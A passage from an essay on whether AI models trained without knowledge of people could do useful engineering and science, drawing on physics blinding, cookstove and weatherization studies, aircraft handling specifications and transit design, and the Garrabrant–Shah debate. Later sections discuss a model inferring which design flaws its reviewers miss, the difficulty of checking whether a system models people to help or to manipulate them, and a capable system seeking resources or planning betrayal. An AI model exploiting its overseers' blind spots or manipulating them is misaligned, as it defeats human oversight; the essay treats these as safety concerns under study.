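Physicists' expectations can affect their results even though the particles they study have none. To get a result from detector readings, physicists must decide which events to discard as noise and how to correct for faults in the equipment. A team that sees the result after each decision may look hard for errors while the answer is surprising and stop once it looks right. If ten independent ways of selecting events were equally defensible, the chance that at least one would produce a spurious effect at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real selections overlap, so the chance would be lower, but a physicist who hoped for an effect could still find a spurious one without cheating.

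Many teams now use blind analysis, which hides the result from them until they have settled on a method. They may hide the part of the data where a new particle would appear, or add a secret number to the result. At Fermilab, a laboratory near Chicago, physicists timed the wobble of muons, heavier relatives of the electron, in a magnetic field. Two people outside the experiment set its clock to a slightly wrong frequency and kept the value in sealed envelopes. The team finished the analysis before anyone opened the envelopes in February 2021, so nobody could have steered the result towards the theoretical prediction or away from it.

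Blind analysis does not detect faulty equipment. In 2011 the team running the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from the CERN laboratory near Geneva had arrived about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. The team had used out-of-date timing corrections until the analysis was complete, so that nobody could see the answer early. The result was still wrong, mainly because an optical cable was badly connected.

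A human-blind model has no reputation to protect, but it might still lean towards accepted values, because developers who train a model on solved problems reward it for reproducing the known answers. Its operators could guard against this in the same way, by adding a secret number. This requires no knowledge of people, although a designer who had never seen a colleague stop checking too early might not think of it.

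### AI systems that run studies and predict choices

AI systems have begun to run experiments on people. *Virtuous Machines* (2025), by Gabrielle Wehr and colleagues, describes a system that designed three psychology studies on visual memory, mental rotation and the vividness of mental images. It collected new data online from 288 participants, wrote its own analysis software and drafted the papers. Its developers judged its methods comparable to those of experienced researchers but found it weaker at conceptual nuance and at interpreting results in light of theory. People do these tasks alone at a screen, and the system could draw on decades of published designs for them. The studies did not test whether it could handle a different kind of problem, such as persuading a frightened patient to come back for a year of appointments.

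Other researchers train models to predict participants' choices, which could let a designer try out an experiment before recruiting anyone. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen language models on 10.7 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 experiments. They scored each model by the probability it gave to what a person actually did. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), the typical probability rose from 48% to 59% for new participants in experiments it had trained on. That nearly matches Centaur, an earlier model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same data.

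The larger models were clearly better on eighteen new experiments. Only three of the fourteen models trained on human choices beat the best model without that training, though all fourteen had beaten it on the familiar experiments. The training helped least on new experiments, even though designers most need predictions for experiments that nobody has run.

Critics had suspected that models trained to predict people's choices ignore the task and merely continue patterns in a person's earlier answers, such as pressing the same button again. Oh and Gobet tested this by blanking out what participants saw and the feedback they got, while leaving their past choices visible to the models. The models lost about three-quarters of what they had gained from training, so they were using more than the pattern of choices.

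Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, assembled nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants and tested how well models predicted them before and after the training that turns the models into assistants. The assistants' predictions were consistently worse. The loss was small, between 0.07 and 0.14 standard deviations on average, but in one family of models it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. The researchers suggest this happens because developers reward correct answers, which people often don't give. Telling the models a participant's age, gender, nationality and education barely changed how well they predicted that person's choices.

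An assistant is therefore a poor choice to play the participants in a planned trial. The simulated patients who behaved too much alike also suggest this. These data also come mostly from laboratory tasks. They could help a designer estimate how often people will choose a gamble, but they contain little about who will recognise a drug by its effects or drop out of a trial in its third month.

### The trial a human-blind model would design

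Much of trial design is mathematics that also applies to wheat fields and steel bars. A human-blind model could calculate how many participants a trial needs, randomly assign them to groups balanced for age and severity, and set rules for stopping early. It could also choose the estimators and test how much missing results might change the conclusion. Given the spread of scores in the second MDMA trial, it would calculate that about 40 people in each group gave a 90% chance of detecting a nine-point difference. It would probably rate the actual trial, which treated 104 people, as more than large enough.

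An AI without knowledge of people would have no reason to include a placebo, except perhaps to check whether the other ingredients of the capsule had any effect. It would treat a symptom score like a thermometer reading and see no harm in telling the therapists who was getting the drug. It would assume that participants drop out at random, as test pieces might be lost by accident.

The people running the trial could supply most of this as rules, and a human-blind model could follow the FDA's letter to Lykos point by point. However, the signs that tell participants which treatment they received vary, from a change in mood to a dry mouth or a surgical scar. Whoever designs the placebo has to predict what participants will notice and what they will conclude from it, and whoever writes a cover story has to know what they will believe. The participants have agreed to this, but the work still requires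 skill at keeping people from finding something out, which is much closer to manipulation than knowing how long a driver takes to brake.

Human staff could keep that part of the work and leave the statistics to the model, giving it the few numbers it needs. People often estimate one of these, the compliance rate c, badly. If they told the model to expect 80% compliance and the true figure was 30%, the trial would need about seven times as many participants as the model had calculated.

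## Whether a working technology is adopted, maintained and worth its cost

Laboratory tests can measure how much fuel a new stove saves, but whether the stove is worth paying to distribute also depends on how many households accept one, how often they cook on it and whether they keep it in repair. Engineers face the same gap between efficacy and effectiveness that doctors face when patients don't take their pills, but the benefit can be lost at more stages.

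### From the laboratory to the household

A rough estimate multiplies the losses together:

actual saving = laboratory saving × share who adopt × share of use × upkeep × (1 − rebound)

Upkeep is the fraction of laboratory performance that remains after wear and neglect. Rebound is the fraction of the saving that is lost because people use a service more when it becomes cheaper to run.

Suppose a stove burns 40% less wood than an open fire. Half the households in a district accept one, cook half their meals on it and keep it in perfect repair. Because their wood goes further, they cook more, which uses up 20% of the saving. The district then burns 0.40 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.8 = 8% less wood, a fifth of what the laboratory result suggests. If cracks and blocked chimneys reduce the stoves' performance by a quarter, the saving drops to 6%.

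### Improved stoves in Orissa

The nonprofit Gram Vikas planned to build better stoves for about 15,000 households in Orissa, one of India's poorest states. The stove was made mostly of mud, cost about $12.50, and had an enclosed fire, a chimney and room for two pots. In laboratory tests it used less wood and gave off less smoke than a traditional stove. Households contributed mud, labour and about 75 cents.

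*Up in Smoke* (Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone, 2016) reports a randomised trial built into the programme. In 44 villages with 2,575 households, a public lottery decided who got a stove at the start, who got one about two years later, and who had to wait until the end. Over four years, the researchers recorded the condition of the stoves, asked what people had cooked on them, and measured carbon monoxide in the main cook's breath, which rises with the amount of smoke inhaled.

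Winning the lottery raised the share of households with one of the new stoves by 62 percentage points, but the share with one in good condition by only 36 points. About 60% of owners of a stove in good condition said they used it properly, which included cleaning it in the past week. Multiplying 36 by 60% gives about 22 households in every 100 with a stove in good condition that they said they used properly. Families also kept cooking on their old stoves. Winners cooked only three more of their roughly 14 weekly meals on any clean stove in good condition than other households did, and fewer than two more in the third year.

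In the first year, the winners' main cooks had 7.5% less carbon monoxide in their breath than other cooks, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The researchers detected no difference after that, and no improvement in lung function, coughs or birth weight in any year. Households used as much wood per meal as before, with a margin of error that allows for a saving of at most about 6%. If the stove had saved 40% on each of the three extra meals, wood use would have dropped by about 9%. The stove therefore probably saved less than 40% in real kitchens, perhaps because people used it wrongly or used both stoves at once.

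The laboratory tests left out the chore of cleaning a chimney and the possibility that a family would keep using the old stove alongside the new one. Gram Vikas knew a good deal about villagers and had planned for some of this. It held training sessions and paid a local person in each village to promote proper use, and about 86% of the first winners said they had received some training. These measures did not solve the problem, which a designer who knew nothing about people would have missed.

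Asking the owners would not have helped much. Most households believed that the new stoves used less wood, and 89% of owners surveyed at the end would have recommended one. Their answers were about as poor a guide as those of the women who told researchers, before the VOICE trial, that they would use a daily gel.

RESPIRE, an earlier trial in Guatemala, comes closer to showing what a stove can do when someone else maintains it. Field workers inspected the stoves every week and arranged repairs, and the women's exposure to carbon monoxide fell by about 60%. Those stoves cost $100 to $150 each, so the inspections may not account for the whole difference. Even this reduction did not detectably improve the women's lung function, possibly because smoke has to fall much further before health improves. That would be a fact about lungs, which a human-blind model could know.

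### Free insulation that few households took

The federally funded US Weatherization Assistance Program pays for insulation, draught-proofing and new furnaces in the homes of people on low incomes. An auditor inspects the house and enters the details into software that predicts how much energy each improvement would save. The programme pays only for improvements whose predicted savings at least cover their cost.

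Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram (2018), in *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver*, studied a programme that offered households free weatherization worth about $5,000. From about 30,000 Michigan households that appeared to qualify, they randomly chose about a quarter and hired a firm with long experience of door-to-door campaigns to encourage them to apply. Its staff made almost 7,000 home visits and more than 32,000 phone calls, filled in forms with applicants, and sometimes drove them to the agency's office. The campaign raised the share of homes weatherized from under 1% to only about 6%, and cost more than $1,000 for each additional home.

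Applicants had to provide utility bills, proof of earnings, the deeds to the house and a social security card for everyone living there. About 15% of the encouraged households applied. Some of them did not finish the paperwork or did not qualify, and others were still waiting when the money ran out. The software could not account for any of this, or for people who did not want the work done.

The researchers measured the energy saved by comparing the bills of all the encouraged households with those of the others and adjusting for the difference in participation, as a trial analyst does when some patients don't take the drug. The improvements cut energy use by about 20%, or 17 million British thermal units (about 5,000 kilowatt-hours) a year. The software had predicted a saving of 56 million. The improvements cost about $4,600, and over their 16-year life they saved energy worth about $2,350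 at a 6% discount rate.

The shortfall in savings might have been due to rebound, in which families turn up the heating once their houses are better insulated. To test this, the researchers sent staff to several hundred homes on cold days. Weatherised homes were 0.65°F warmer on average, a difference that could be due to chance, and their thermostats were set about 0.6°F lower. Heating a home by an extra 0.65°F costs about $7 a winter, whereas the shortfall was about $420 a year.

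Fowlie and colleagues think the software is the most likely cause. It overestimated the homes' gas use before the work by more than 25%, so it probably treated them as leakier than they were. Part of this error may come from people's behavior, because a family that can't afford to heat every room will use less gas than the software expects. But an engineer who knew nothing about people could have corrected the error without knowing its cause, by checking the predictions against past bills.

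The result also casts doubt on a common explanation for why so few households make energy improvements that appear to pay for themselves. Economists have often suggested that people are short-sighted or inattentive. Fowlie and colleagues calculate that a household paying for this work itself would have expected a return of about 12% a year from the software's figures, but would actually have lost about 2% a year. Many people who turn down such investments may be right. Anyone who trusted the software and knew the literature on human bias would have looked for the error in the households' judgment rather than in the software's predictions.

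### New air conditioners that used more electricity

Between 2009 and 2012, a Mexican government programme helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. The old appliance had to be at least ten years old, and the programme destroyed it so that nobody could keep using it. *Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2014) measured the effect using the electricity bills of every residential customer in the country. Households that replaced a refrigerator used 8% less electricity, about a quarter of the saving that earlier studies had forecast. Those that replaced an air conditioner used more electricity than before. In a 2012 version of the study, Davis and colleagues put the increase at 6 kilowatt-hours a month on average and at more than 20 in summer, with almost no change in winter.

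Economists predict rebound from the price elasticity of a service, which is roughly the percentage by which people increase their use of it when its cost falls by 1%. If a new machine needs a fraction s less energy for each hour of cooling, each hour costs a fraction s less. With a constant elasticity e, the household then buys more hours, and its energy use changes to

new use / old use = (1 − s)^(1 − e)

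If a new air conditioner needs 30% less electricity per hour, a household with an e of 0.2 saves 25%, close to the engineer's figure. With an e of 1 it saves nothing, and with an e of 1.5 it uses about 20% more than before. Setting e to zero in the formula gives the engineering estimate, just as the stopping formula for roads still gives an answer when the driver's reaction time is zero.

Somebody could give a human-blind model an elasticity, since it is a number, but elasticities differ from one service to another. Davis and colleagues point out that a household has few substitutes for a refrigerator, and people don't start using a second one because the first is cheap to run. Someone who is too hot can use a fan, put up with the heat or switch on the air conditioner, and the choice depends partly on the cost. Mexican households also paid a higher rate per unit of electricity as they used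 more, so an efficient appliance could move them to a lower rate and make extra cooling cheaper still.

Rebound was only part of the explanation. Some buyers chose larger models or features such as an ice dispenser in the refrigerator door, and many of the old appliances were probably working badly or not at all. Replacing a broken air conditioner adds to the electricity bill, however efficient the new one is. The engineering forecasts assumed that households would replace each appliance with a similar one and use it as before.

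These errors can turn a good subsidy into a bad one. Davis and colleagues calculate the net benefit of a replacement programme by subtracting the subsidy from the value of the pollution avoided per appliance, then multiplying by the number of households that take part. Suppose the subsidy is $100 and engineers expect each replacement to avoid $160 of harm. The programme gains $60 per household, so it makes sense to recruit as many as possible. If the true saving is a quarter of the forecast, each replacement avoids only $40 of harm, and every additional household costs the public $60. Households that would have bought a new refrigerator anyway make the result worse, because they collect the subsidy without adding to the savings. In the 2013 version, Davis and colleagues estimated that the Mexican programme spent more than $500 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided.

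The extra electricity gave people cooler homes, so it was not simply wasted. Fowlie and colleagues show how to value this kind of gain. Before the work, households could have had an extra degree of warmth for $2.17 a month and chose not to, so it was worth less than that to them. Afterwards the price fell to $1.67 and some may have bought it, in which case it was worth at least that much to them. For a rise of 0.65°F, the net gain is at most 0.65 × (2.17 − 1.67), or about 32 cents a month. The gain from air conditioning in a Mexican summer could be much larger, and a planner who counted only kilowatt-hours would leave it out.

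### How much of the gap is behaviour

The Michigan result suggests that poor engineering estimates can matter more than rebound, and a larger study of weatherised homes also suggests this. *Decomposing the Wedge Between Projected and Realized Returns in Energy Efficiency Programs* (Christensen, Francisco and colleagues, 2021) covered more than 9,800 homes in the Illinois branch of the same federal programme. It used machine learning to predict what each home's bills would have been without weatherisation, and found that homes achieved about 51% of the projected savings on average.

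They then estimated how much of the shortfall each of three causes could explain. Errors in the engineering model, mainly about wall insulation, could account for up to 41%, and rebound for up to 6%. Uneven workmanship could account for up to 43%, which is how much the shortfall would shrink if every contractor did as well as the best 5%. The causes can overlap.

Workmanship also depends on behaviour, but the installer's rather than the householder's. Insulation blown into a wall is hard to inspect afterwards, and Fowlie and colleagues note that contracts in this industry don't penalise failure to deliver the promised savings. An engineer who assumed perfect installation would overestimate the benefit and see no reason to pay for inspections or write a different contract. So knowledge of people matters a good deal even if rebound is small.

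Some programmes come closer to their projections. Christensen and colleagues cite an evaluation of insulation and draught-proofing in Massachusetts that found 73% of the projected savings. A programme that misses its projections can still be worthwhile. In Illinois, the energy-related benefits exceeded the costs in about 42% of homes. Engineering estimates should be most accurate where nobody has to change what they do. If a town fits more efficient lamps to its street lights and keeps them on the same timer, one maintenance department controls adoption, use and upkeep, and the saving should be close to the laboratory figure unless the council decides to light more streets.

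Forecasts that do include people can also fail, sometimes by underestimating adoption. Davis and Gertler used household data from 2010 to predict how many Mexican homes would buy air conditioners, based on each household's spending and the local heat. Their model allowed spending to matter more in warmer places and assumed that spending would grow by 2% a year. Adoption has since run ahead of the forecast, and Davis and Gertler (2025) ask why. The model did not require an understanding of what it is like to be hot, so a human-blind planner with the same survey data could have built it and made the same error.

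### What a planner without knowledge of people would rank wrongly

A human-blind planner could work out what a stove costs to make, how much wood it burns per litre of boiled water, how long the clay lasts and how much heat escapes through a wall. It could also calculate the energy price at which an improvement pays for itself. If all the options lost the same fraction of their benefit in use, the planner would overestimate the savings but still put the options in the right order. In practice the losses differ, as in these two invented stoves:

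| | Stove A | Stove B |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory saving | 40% | 20% |
| Households that adopt it | 50% | 70% |
| Share of meals cooked on it | 50% | 80% |
| Performance kept after wear | 60% | 95% |
| Saving left after extra use | 80% | 90% |
| Actual saving | 4.8% | 9.6% |

Stove A has a chimney that needs regular cleaning and openings that fit only some pots. Stove B is simpler and does less, but it suits the way people already cook. The planner would choose A because it saves twice as much wood in the laboratory, although B saves twice as much in use.

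It would also spend the research budget in the wrong place. Improving stove A's laboratory saving from 40% to 50% would raise the actual saving from 4.8% to 6%. Paying someone to clean the chimneys, so that the stoves kept 90% of their performance instead of 60%, would raise it to 7.2%. A designer could also remove the need for maintenance. Bed nets once needed regular re-treatment with insecticide, which project staff did every six months in some of the main trials. Newer nets keep their insecticide and are more comfortable to sleep under. A human-blind chemist could have developed the long-lasting treatment, but someone would have had to explain why it was useful when re-treating an old net worked just as well.

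The Illinois software lists the possible improvements to a house in order of predicted savings per dollar, and contractors work down the list until the money runs out or the next item would not pay for itself. An error in the ranking can therefore direct money to the wrong improvements. Suppose wall and attic insulation each cost $1,500, and the software predicts that the walls will save $3,000 and the attic $2,400, so the contractors insulate the walls first. If the walls deliver 30% of their predicted savings and the attic would deliver 70%, the walls save $900, and there may be no money left for the attic, which would have saved $1,680.

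Knowing more about people would not always improve the decision. In Michigan, a planner skilled at persuasion could perhaps have got 20% of households to accept the free energy-saving work instead of 6%. But the work cost about $4,600 per home and saved about $2,350 in energy, so the programme would have lost more money. The planner needed to measure the houses better before trying to persuade more people to take part.

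An AI planner that lacks knowledge of people is safer if it is given adoption rates from a pilot than if it is taught how to raise them, because the rates reveal little about how to influence anyone. But the pilot has to run long enough to show whether people keep using the technology. Hanna and colleagues say that if their study had ended after the first year, they would have wrongly projected that the reduction in smoke would last for several more years.

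## Whether the human part can be written into a specification

In many of these cases, the missing knowledge could fit in a sentence. A road engineer needed a driver's reaction time, a chemist needed to know that an injection should protect for six months, and a planner needed the share of meals that families would cook on a new stove. Supporters of human-blind models can therefore reply that people could use what they know about people to write a specification, a statement of what the design must do. The model could then solve the technical problem without learning, for example, why patients forget their pills.

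Engineers already divide work like this. A firm that makes lift cables needs to know the load and the safety margin, but not who will ride in the lift. In the first half of the twentieth century, American engineers also managed to specify something vaguer, a pilot's feeling that an aircraft handles well.

### How pilots' impressions became numbers

An aircraft is inherently stable if it returns to steady flight after a gust without any action by the pilot. Early engineers disagreed about whether this was desirable, because a very stable aircraft also resists the pilot's attempts to turn it. *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable*, by the aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti (*Invention & Technology*, 1988), describes how the first European experimenters mostly flew models with nobody aboard. These models had to be stable to fly successfully, and the experimenters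 assumed that piloted aircraft needed a great deal of stability too. They left the pilot out of the problem, as a designer without knowledge of people would, and paid too little attention to control, which held back their early attempts to carry a pilot. The Wright brothers, who had learned on gliders they steered themselves, flew an unstable aircraft in 1903.

Opinion stayed divided for years. In 1921 two researchers at the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a US government body, wrote that pilots generally could not tell a stable aircraft from an unstable one, and were equally satisfied with either if the controls were light. By 1935 designers thought the need for some stability was obvious. The pilot's job had changed, though the aerodynamics had not. Flights were longer, so constant corrections were tiring, and pilots had to fly blind on instruments and take their hands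 off the controls to work the radio.

Designers still needed to know how much stability to provide. *What engineers know and how they know it* (Vincenti, 1990) has a chapter on the specifications that American engineers developed between 1918 and 1943. In the 1930s Edward Warner, an adviser on the design of the DC-4 airliner, asked airline pilots, engineers and researchers what they wanted from an aircraft. *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (Soule, 1940) describes how NACA turned the answers into a list of things that instruments could measure and tested it on a five-seat Stinson in 1937.

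One requirement concerned the slow rise and fall that can follow a disturbance. Each cycle had to last at least 40 seconds, and the movement had to shrink to a fifth of its original size within four cycles. The Stinson's cycles were too short at every speed up to 140 miles per hour. Soule warned that most of the numerical limits were unreliable, because nobody had data on what made an aircraft satisfactory to fly.

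Robert Gilruth, another NACA engineer, collected the data. According to Phillips (1998), who worked with him, a test pilot flew a fixed set of manoeuvres while instruments recorded the aircraft's movements and the position of each control and the force on it. The engineers then compared the records with the pilot's opinion. By 1941 they had fully tested 16 aircraft, from light planes to the largest bomber available. How hard the pilot had to pull on the stick for each additional g of acceleration turned out to matter a great deal.

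Gilruth's *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (1941), which NACA published formally in 1943, set limits on how hard a pilot had to pull on the controls for each g. In fighters and other light types, the force had to be less than 6 pounds per g, because pilots considered anything above that heavy. In transports and heavy bombers, it had to be less than 50. In every aircraft, it had to take a pull of at least 30 pounds to reach the structure's maximum allowable load, so that nobody would overload it by accident. For a fighter with an allowable load of 9 g, that minimum works out at about 4 pounds per g, so its designer had to aim for between 4 and 6.

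Gilruth dropped the requirement about the slow oscillation because tests had found no connection between it and how efficiently pilots could fly an aircraft. Phillips explains that pilots' ordinary corrections stopped the oscillation before they noticed it.

Engineers can calculate the stick force from features like tail size, elevator design and the position of the centre of gravity. A human-blind model could therefore design a tail to meet Gilruth's limits without knowing what a heavy stick feels like. This is good evidence for the supporters' reply. The engineers reduced a useful part of a pilot's sense of how an aircraft handles to a few numbers, even though that sense seems like knowledge only pilots can have.

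### Surroundings that respond

*The Sciences of the Artificial* (Simon, 1969) gives a general account of why this can work. Herbert Simon, a social scientist, describes an artefact (something people make for a purpose) as an interface between its inner environment, meaning its material and organisation, and its outer environment, meaning the surroundings in which it operates. A clock will serve as a ship's chronometer if it withstands buffeting. The clockmaker does not have to go to sea, because someone who has been there can write down how far the ship rolls and how hot the cabin gets. Gilruth's limits likewise described the pilot to engineers who might never have flown.

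Behavioural responses change with the design, unlike the rolling of a ship, which is the same whatever clock it carries. Someone may therefore have to revise the specification after each new version the model proposes. Gilruth could also rely on pilots who had flown similar aircraft. *Epistemology In Engineering Learning* (2013) reproduces Vincenti's list of seven elements in the learning process, one of which was the growth of pilots' opinions about what they wanted. Those opinions took decades to develop, and nobody can have them about a kind of machine that nobody has used. Even the well-informed people Warner consulted helped to produce a requirement that pilots turned out not to care about. A model given the 1937 list would have worked on the slow oscillation and had no reason to question that requirement.

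Requirements also go out of date, and Gilruth expected to revise his. Designers of modern fighters make the aircraft unstable so that it responds faster, and let computers move the control surfaces to keep it steady. The aircraft still feels stable to the pilot, but the old rule that the airframe itself should be stable no longer applies. In a thesis on large transport aircraft, Lee (2012) identifies gaps in current design requirements and discusses pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's mistimed corrections make the aircraft's movement worse. This oscillation arises from the interaction between pilot and aircraft, so an engineer cannot describe the pilot once and then consider only the aircraft.

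### A city's transit system in six parts

Kumar and Garrabrant use the design of a mass transit system to show why reviewers could put more trust in an AI system without a human model. They concede that the example also shows a weakness in their proposal, since people will ride the trains and the task seems hard to specify without modelling them. They do not divide the task into parts, but an engineer might do so roughly as follows.

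| Part | What a specification can state | What someone has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel structure | Ground and water pressure, weight of a full train, design life | Almost nothing |
| Signalling | Train speeds, safe gaps, the hardest braking that standing passengers can tolerate | What staff will do when a signal fails |
| Timetable | Trips between each pair of stations, passengers per train | How many people will travel once trains run more often |
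| Station layout | Step heights, passage widths, lift sizes | Where people will wait, and whether they will feel safe at night |
| Fares | The revenue the city needs, who travels free | Who will stop travelling or stop paying |
| Evacuation | Time allowed, width of exits, walking speeds | How soon people will start to leave, and by which exit |

The tunnel is a similar case to the clock on the ship. A surveyor can describe the ground, and what passengers think of the trains does not affect it. Signalling needs a few constants that depend on people. A train travelling at 20 metres per second needs 200 metres to stop if it slows by 1 metre per second every second. It could stop in half the distance by braking twice as hard, but standing passengers might fall over. Someone has to give the model this braking limit, but they only have to do it once.

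The timetable is much harder to specify, because more people travel when trains are frequent. Suppose each train holds 1,000 people, and planners forecast 20,000 passengers an hour, assuming a train every five minutes. The model proposes 20 trains an hour. But if the number of passengers rises with the square root of the number of trains, 20 trains will attract about 25,800. The planners revise the forecast, the model proposes 26 trains, and these attract about 29,400. The sixth proposal, for 34 trains, is the first with enough room for everyone it attracts.

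The planners could have saved time by giving the model the square-root rule, which it could have solved in one step. So a specification can include how people respond, as well as human constants, if somebody has measured the response. But the rule would come from cities with different fares and ways to travel, and the model could not determine whether it held in this one.

The station layout can then upset the timetable. If each train stands at the platform for 30 seconds and the signals need another 75 seconds between trains, the line can run 34 trains an hour, just enough. Boarding might take 10 of those 30 seconds if 200 people spread evenly over 20 doors and one person a second passes through each. If 60 of them instead crowd around the two doors nearest the stairs, boarding takes 30 seconds and the stop lasts 50. The line can then run only 28 trains an hour. The timetable therefore depends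 on where the architect puts the stairs and how far people will walk along a platform. If the city had written separate specifications for the architect and the timetable, neither would cover this.

A designer can sometimes avoid predicting what people will do, as with evacuation. Three staircases that each let 110 people a minute through would clear a platform of 1,200 people in 3.6 minutes, which is within a four-minute limit. But if 60% of them leave by the staircase they came down, that staircase needs about six and a half minutes. The city could try to predict which way people will run, or it could require every staircase to be wide enough for the whole crowd, which would make each one nearly three times as wide. The city can't avoid the prediction when it sets fares, because the amount of money a fare raises depends on who pays it. It would probably set fares itself and give the model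 the resulting number of passengers.

### What a specification leaves out

A human-blind model might also remove the benches, because nobody listed them in the specification, they narrow the platform, and the station would empty faster without them. An architect would keep them without being told, because people get tired. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that explicit goals usually omit things people care about, which is one reason researchers have looked for vaguer instructions that leave the machine to work out what people mean. They find it hard to see how anyone could automate the step from a vague request to a correct specification without modelling people. If people do that step by hand, they become the slowest part of the process.

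Peter Kroes and Anthonie Meijers give a reason why the model could not notice the missing benches by itself. In *The Dual Nature of Technical Artifacts* (2002), they argue that an artefact is a physical object that also has a function, and that functions never appear in physical descriptions of the world. A physical description of a bench might give the height and strength of a steel plate, but not whether the bench does its job well. Kroes argues in *Technical Functions as Dispositions* that a function cannot be separated from the context in which people use the object for some end. On this view, a specification written only in physical terms describes the plate and never mentions sitting. *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program* (2011) objects that the dual-nature account is itself too narrow, because it reduces everything people intend by an artefact to its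 practical function.

This argument seems right about descriptions, but it does not show that a designer has to know what a thing is for. A model could give a stick a force of 5 pounds per g without knowing that pilots steer with it. But it could not recognise a design that met the numbers and defeated their purpose. Gilruth's engineers measured the force in steady turns, so a design could pass their test and still have a stick that went slack in a sudden climb. A test pilot would notice this on the first flight. If only people know what things are for, they have to do much more checking, including for things nobody thought to write down.

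### What a specification gives away

Each requirement added to fix an omission tells the model more about people. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even tasks seemingly unrelated to people reveal something about the motives behind them. A set of puzzles, for example, contains information about whoever designed it. The transit specification would reveal much more. The height of the steps suggests how long people's legs are, the limit on braking shows that hard braking can make them fall, and the square-root rule shows that they dislike waiting. If the city included the 60% figure for the staircase, the model would also learn that frightened people go back the way they came.

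Most of this would not help a manipulator, but the remark about frightened people might, and the reviewers' comments could be worse. If engineers reject thirty designs and explain each rejection, the model can learn which flaws they notice and begin to infer which ones they miss, which is the knowledge the proposal was meant to keep from it. The engineers could reveal less by giving a fresh copy of the model the corrected requirements, without the reasons, in each round. That copy would then have no information about an earlier mistake unless someone had turned it into a requirement.

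Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that a system might solve a task that has nothing to do with people, such as proving theorems or building objects atom by atom, and still leave it unclear how to use the result to make the future better. Giving everyone such a system would not guarantee that anyone's values were realised. They also accept that the best way to do some tasks may be to copy parts of human thinking, and that these parts may carry information about human preferences that is hard to remove.

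### Garrabrant and Shah on whether to try

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, argued in a comment on the 2019 essay that avoiding human models necessarily reduces performance a lot. He measures what a system knows about people's wishes in bits, each of which halves the range of things the system might do. The most useful systems will be those that get the most bits and interpret them correctly, and a system that knows in detail what people want already understands people very well. Withholding that knowledge therefore limits how useful a system can be.

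Suppose a station involves twenty yes-or-no choices that matter to passengers, which makes about a million possible stations. If a specification settles fifteen of the choices, 32 possibilities are left, and reviewers could look at all of them and pick one. If the specification for a more complicated station left fifty choices open, about a quadrillion possibilities would remain, and the reviewers would have to tell the model what they wanted.

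Shah also argued that because human-blind systems would be less useful, they could matter only if the world agreed not to build more useful ones, or if one group got far enough ahead to stop others from building them. He thought the second case unlikely. That group's system would also have to help it gain control without being able to consider how society would react, so people would have to make the plans.

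In a recorded conversation with Garrabrant in February 2021 about their disagreement, Shah proposed treating human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10 rather than something a system has or lacks. He said a system's place on the scale depends mainly on its task and much less on the source of its training feedback. A system that does physics need not learn much about people, even if people train it, but one that sells things must.

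Garrabrant replied that the feedback also matters if people judge how a system reasons as well as whether its answer is right. Several leading safety proposals depend on that kind of supervision, and the system could learn a lot about its supervisors from it even if the task was pure physics. Shah accepted this and said he had started with a stronger claim. He guessed that feedback on reasoning might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, a figure he admitted making up, but give a sales or marketing system only about 1% more.

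Since the essay, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models had become that a system without one would be easier to check. He thought that after perhaps twenty years of work, researchers might be able to look inside a very capable system and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about people. He saw no hope of telling whether a system thinking about people meant to help or to manipulate them. A developer could therefore enforce a rule against any modelling of people more easily than one against modelling them for the wrong purpose.

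Shah agreed that supervision becomes harder when the task is close to manipulation, but he was much more optimistic that people could do it well enough. He also thought that a science system somewhat smarter than people would be the safer choice, because it could not plan a successful betrayal without understanding them, but that a vastly smarter one with goals would probably want more resources. That would give it a reason to study the world, including people, and it could learn about them very quickly. Garrabrant answered that he did not want to use such systems forever.

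They agreed that the two routes carry different risks. A system that cannot learn from people how to reason has to find out by some other process, perhaps one like evolution, and the result may be alien and hard to understand. A system that does learn from people may be hard to check for manipulation. Garrabrant was not sure which risk was greater and wanted researchers to study both.

Garrabrant and Shah both thought the human-blind route was unlikely to work. Garrabrant gave a moderate probability that such systems are significantly easier to make safe, and a small but not negligible probability that they could be enough to save the world. He argued that the route still deserved a lot of attention because he was pessimistic about the alternatives too. Shah thought success was at least a hundred times more likely with human supervision and would not have spent resources on the human-blind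 route.

Garrabrant's check looks easy to apply to some parts of the transit system and awkward for others. Inspectors could fairly treat any sign of reasoning about people as a warning in a model that designs tunnels. A model that designs timetables would need at least the square-root rule, so inspectors would have to allow that much modelling of people, forbid anything richer, and decide where the limit was. This resembles the harder distinction Garrabrant wanted to avoid, although a rule about how many people catch trains is still far from a theory of how to deceive an engineer.

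A listener doubted that a system unable to deal with people could compete with other systems or do much for AI safety. Garrabrant had mentioned brain scanning as a possible use, but the listener was not fully convinced and asked for another example. Garrabrant said he had no good one based on today's physics. He could imagine different physics under which such a system would be enough, so the idea did not seem obviously bad to him in principle. Shah agreed that such systems would probably be uncompetitive. He thought a system could learn general reasoning from people much more easily than it could discover it alone. After the conversation, Shah wrote that it was worth pushing AI towards tasks such as physics and engineering, and away from sales and marketing, whatever one thought of the technical research. Garrabrant said he wanted to know whether a system could do science better than people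 without learning from them, even if he did not yet know what he would do with the answer.

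## What data filtering experiments show, and the test that is missing

Garrabrant and Shah had no experiment that could settle their disagreement, and nobody appears to have since published a study that removed knowledge of people from a model's training text and then tested the model on engineering or medicine. Researchers have removed other subjects, though, and their results show how much filtering out one subject harms a model's performance on related ones.

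### What filtered models lose and keep

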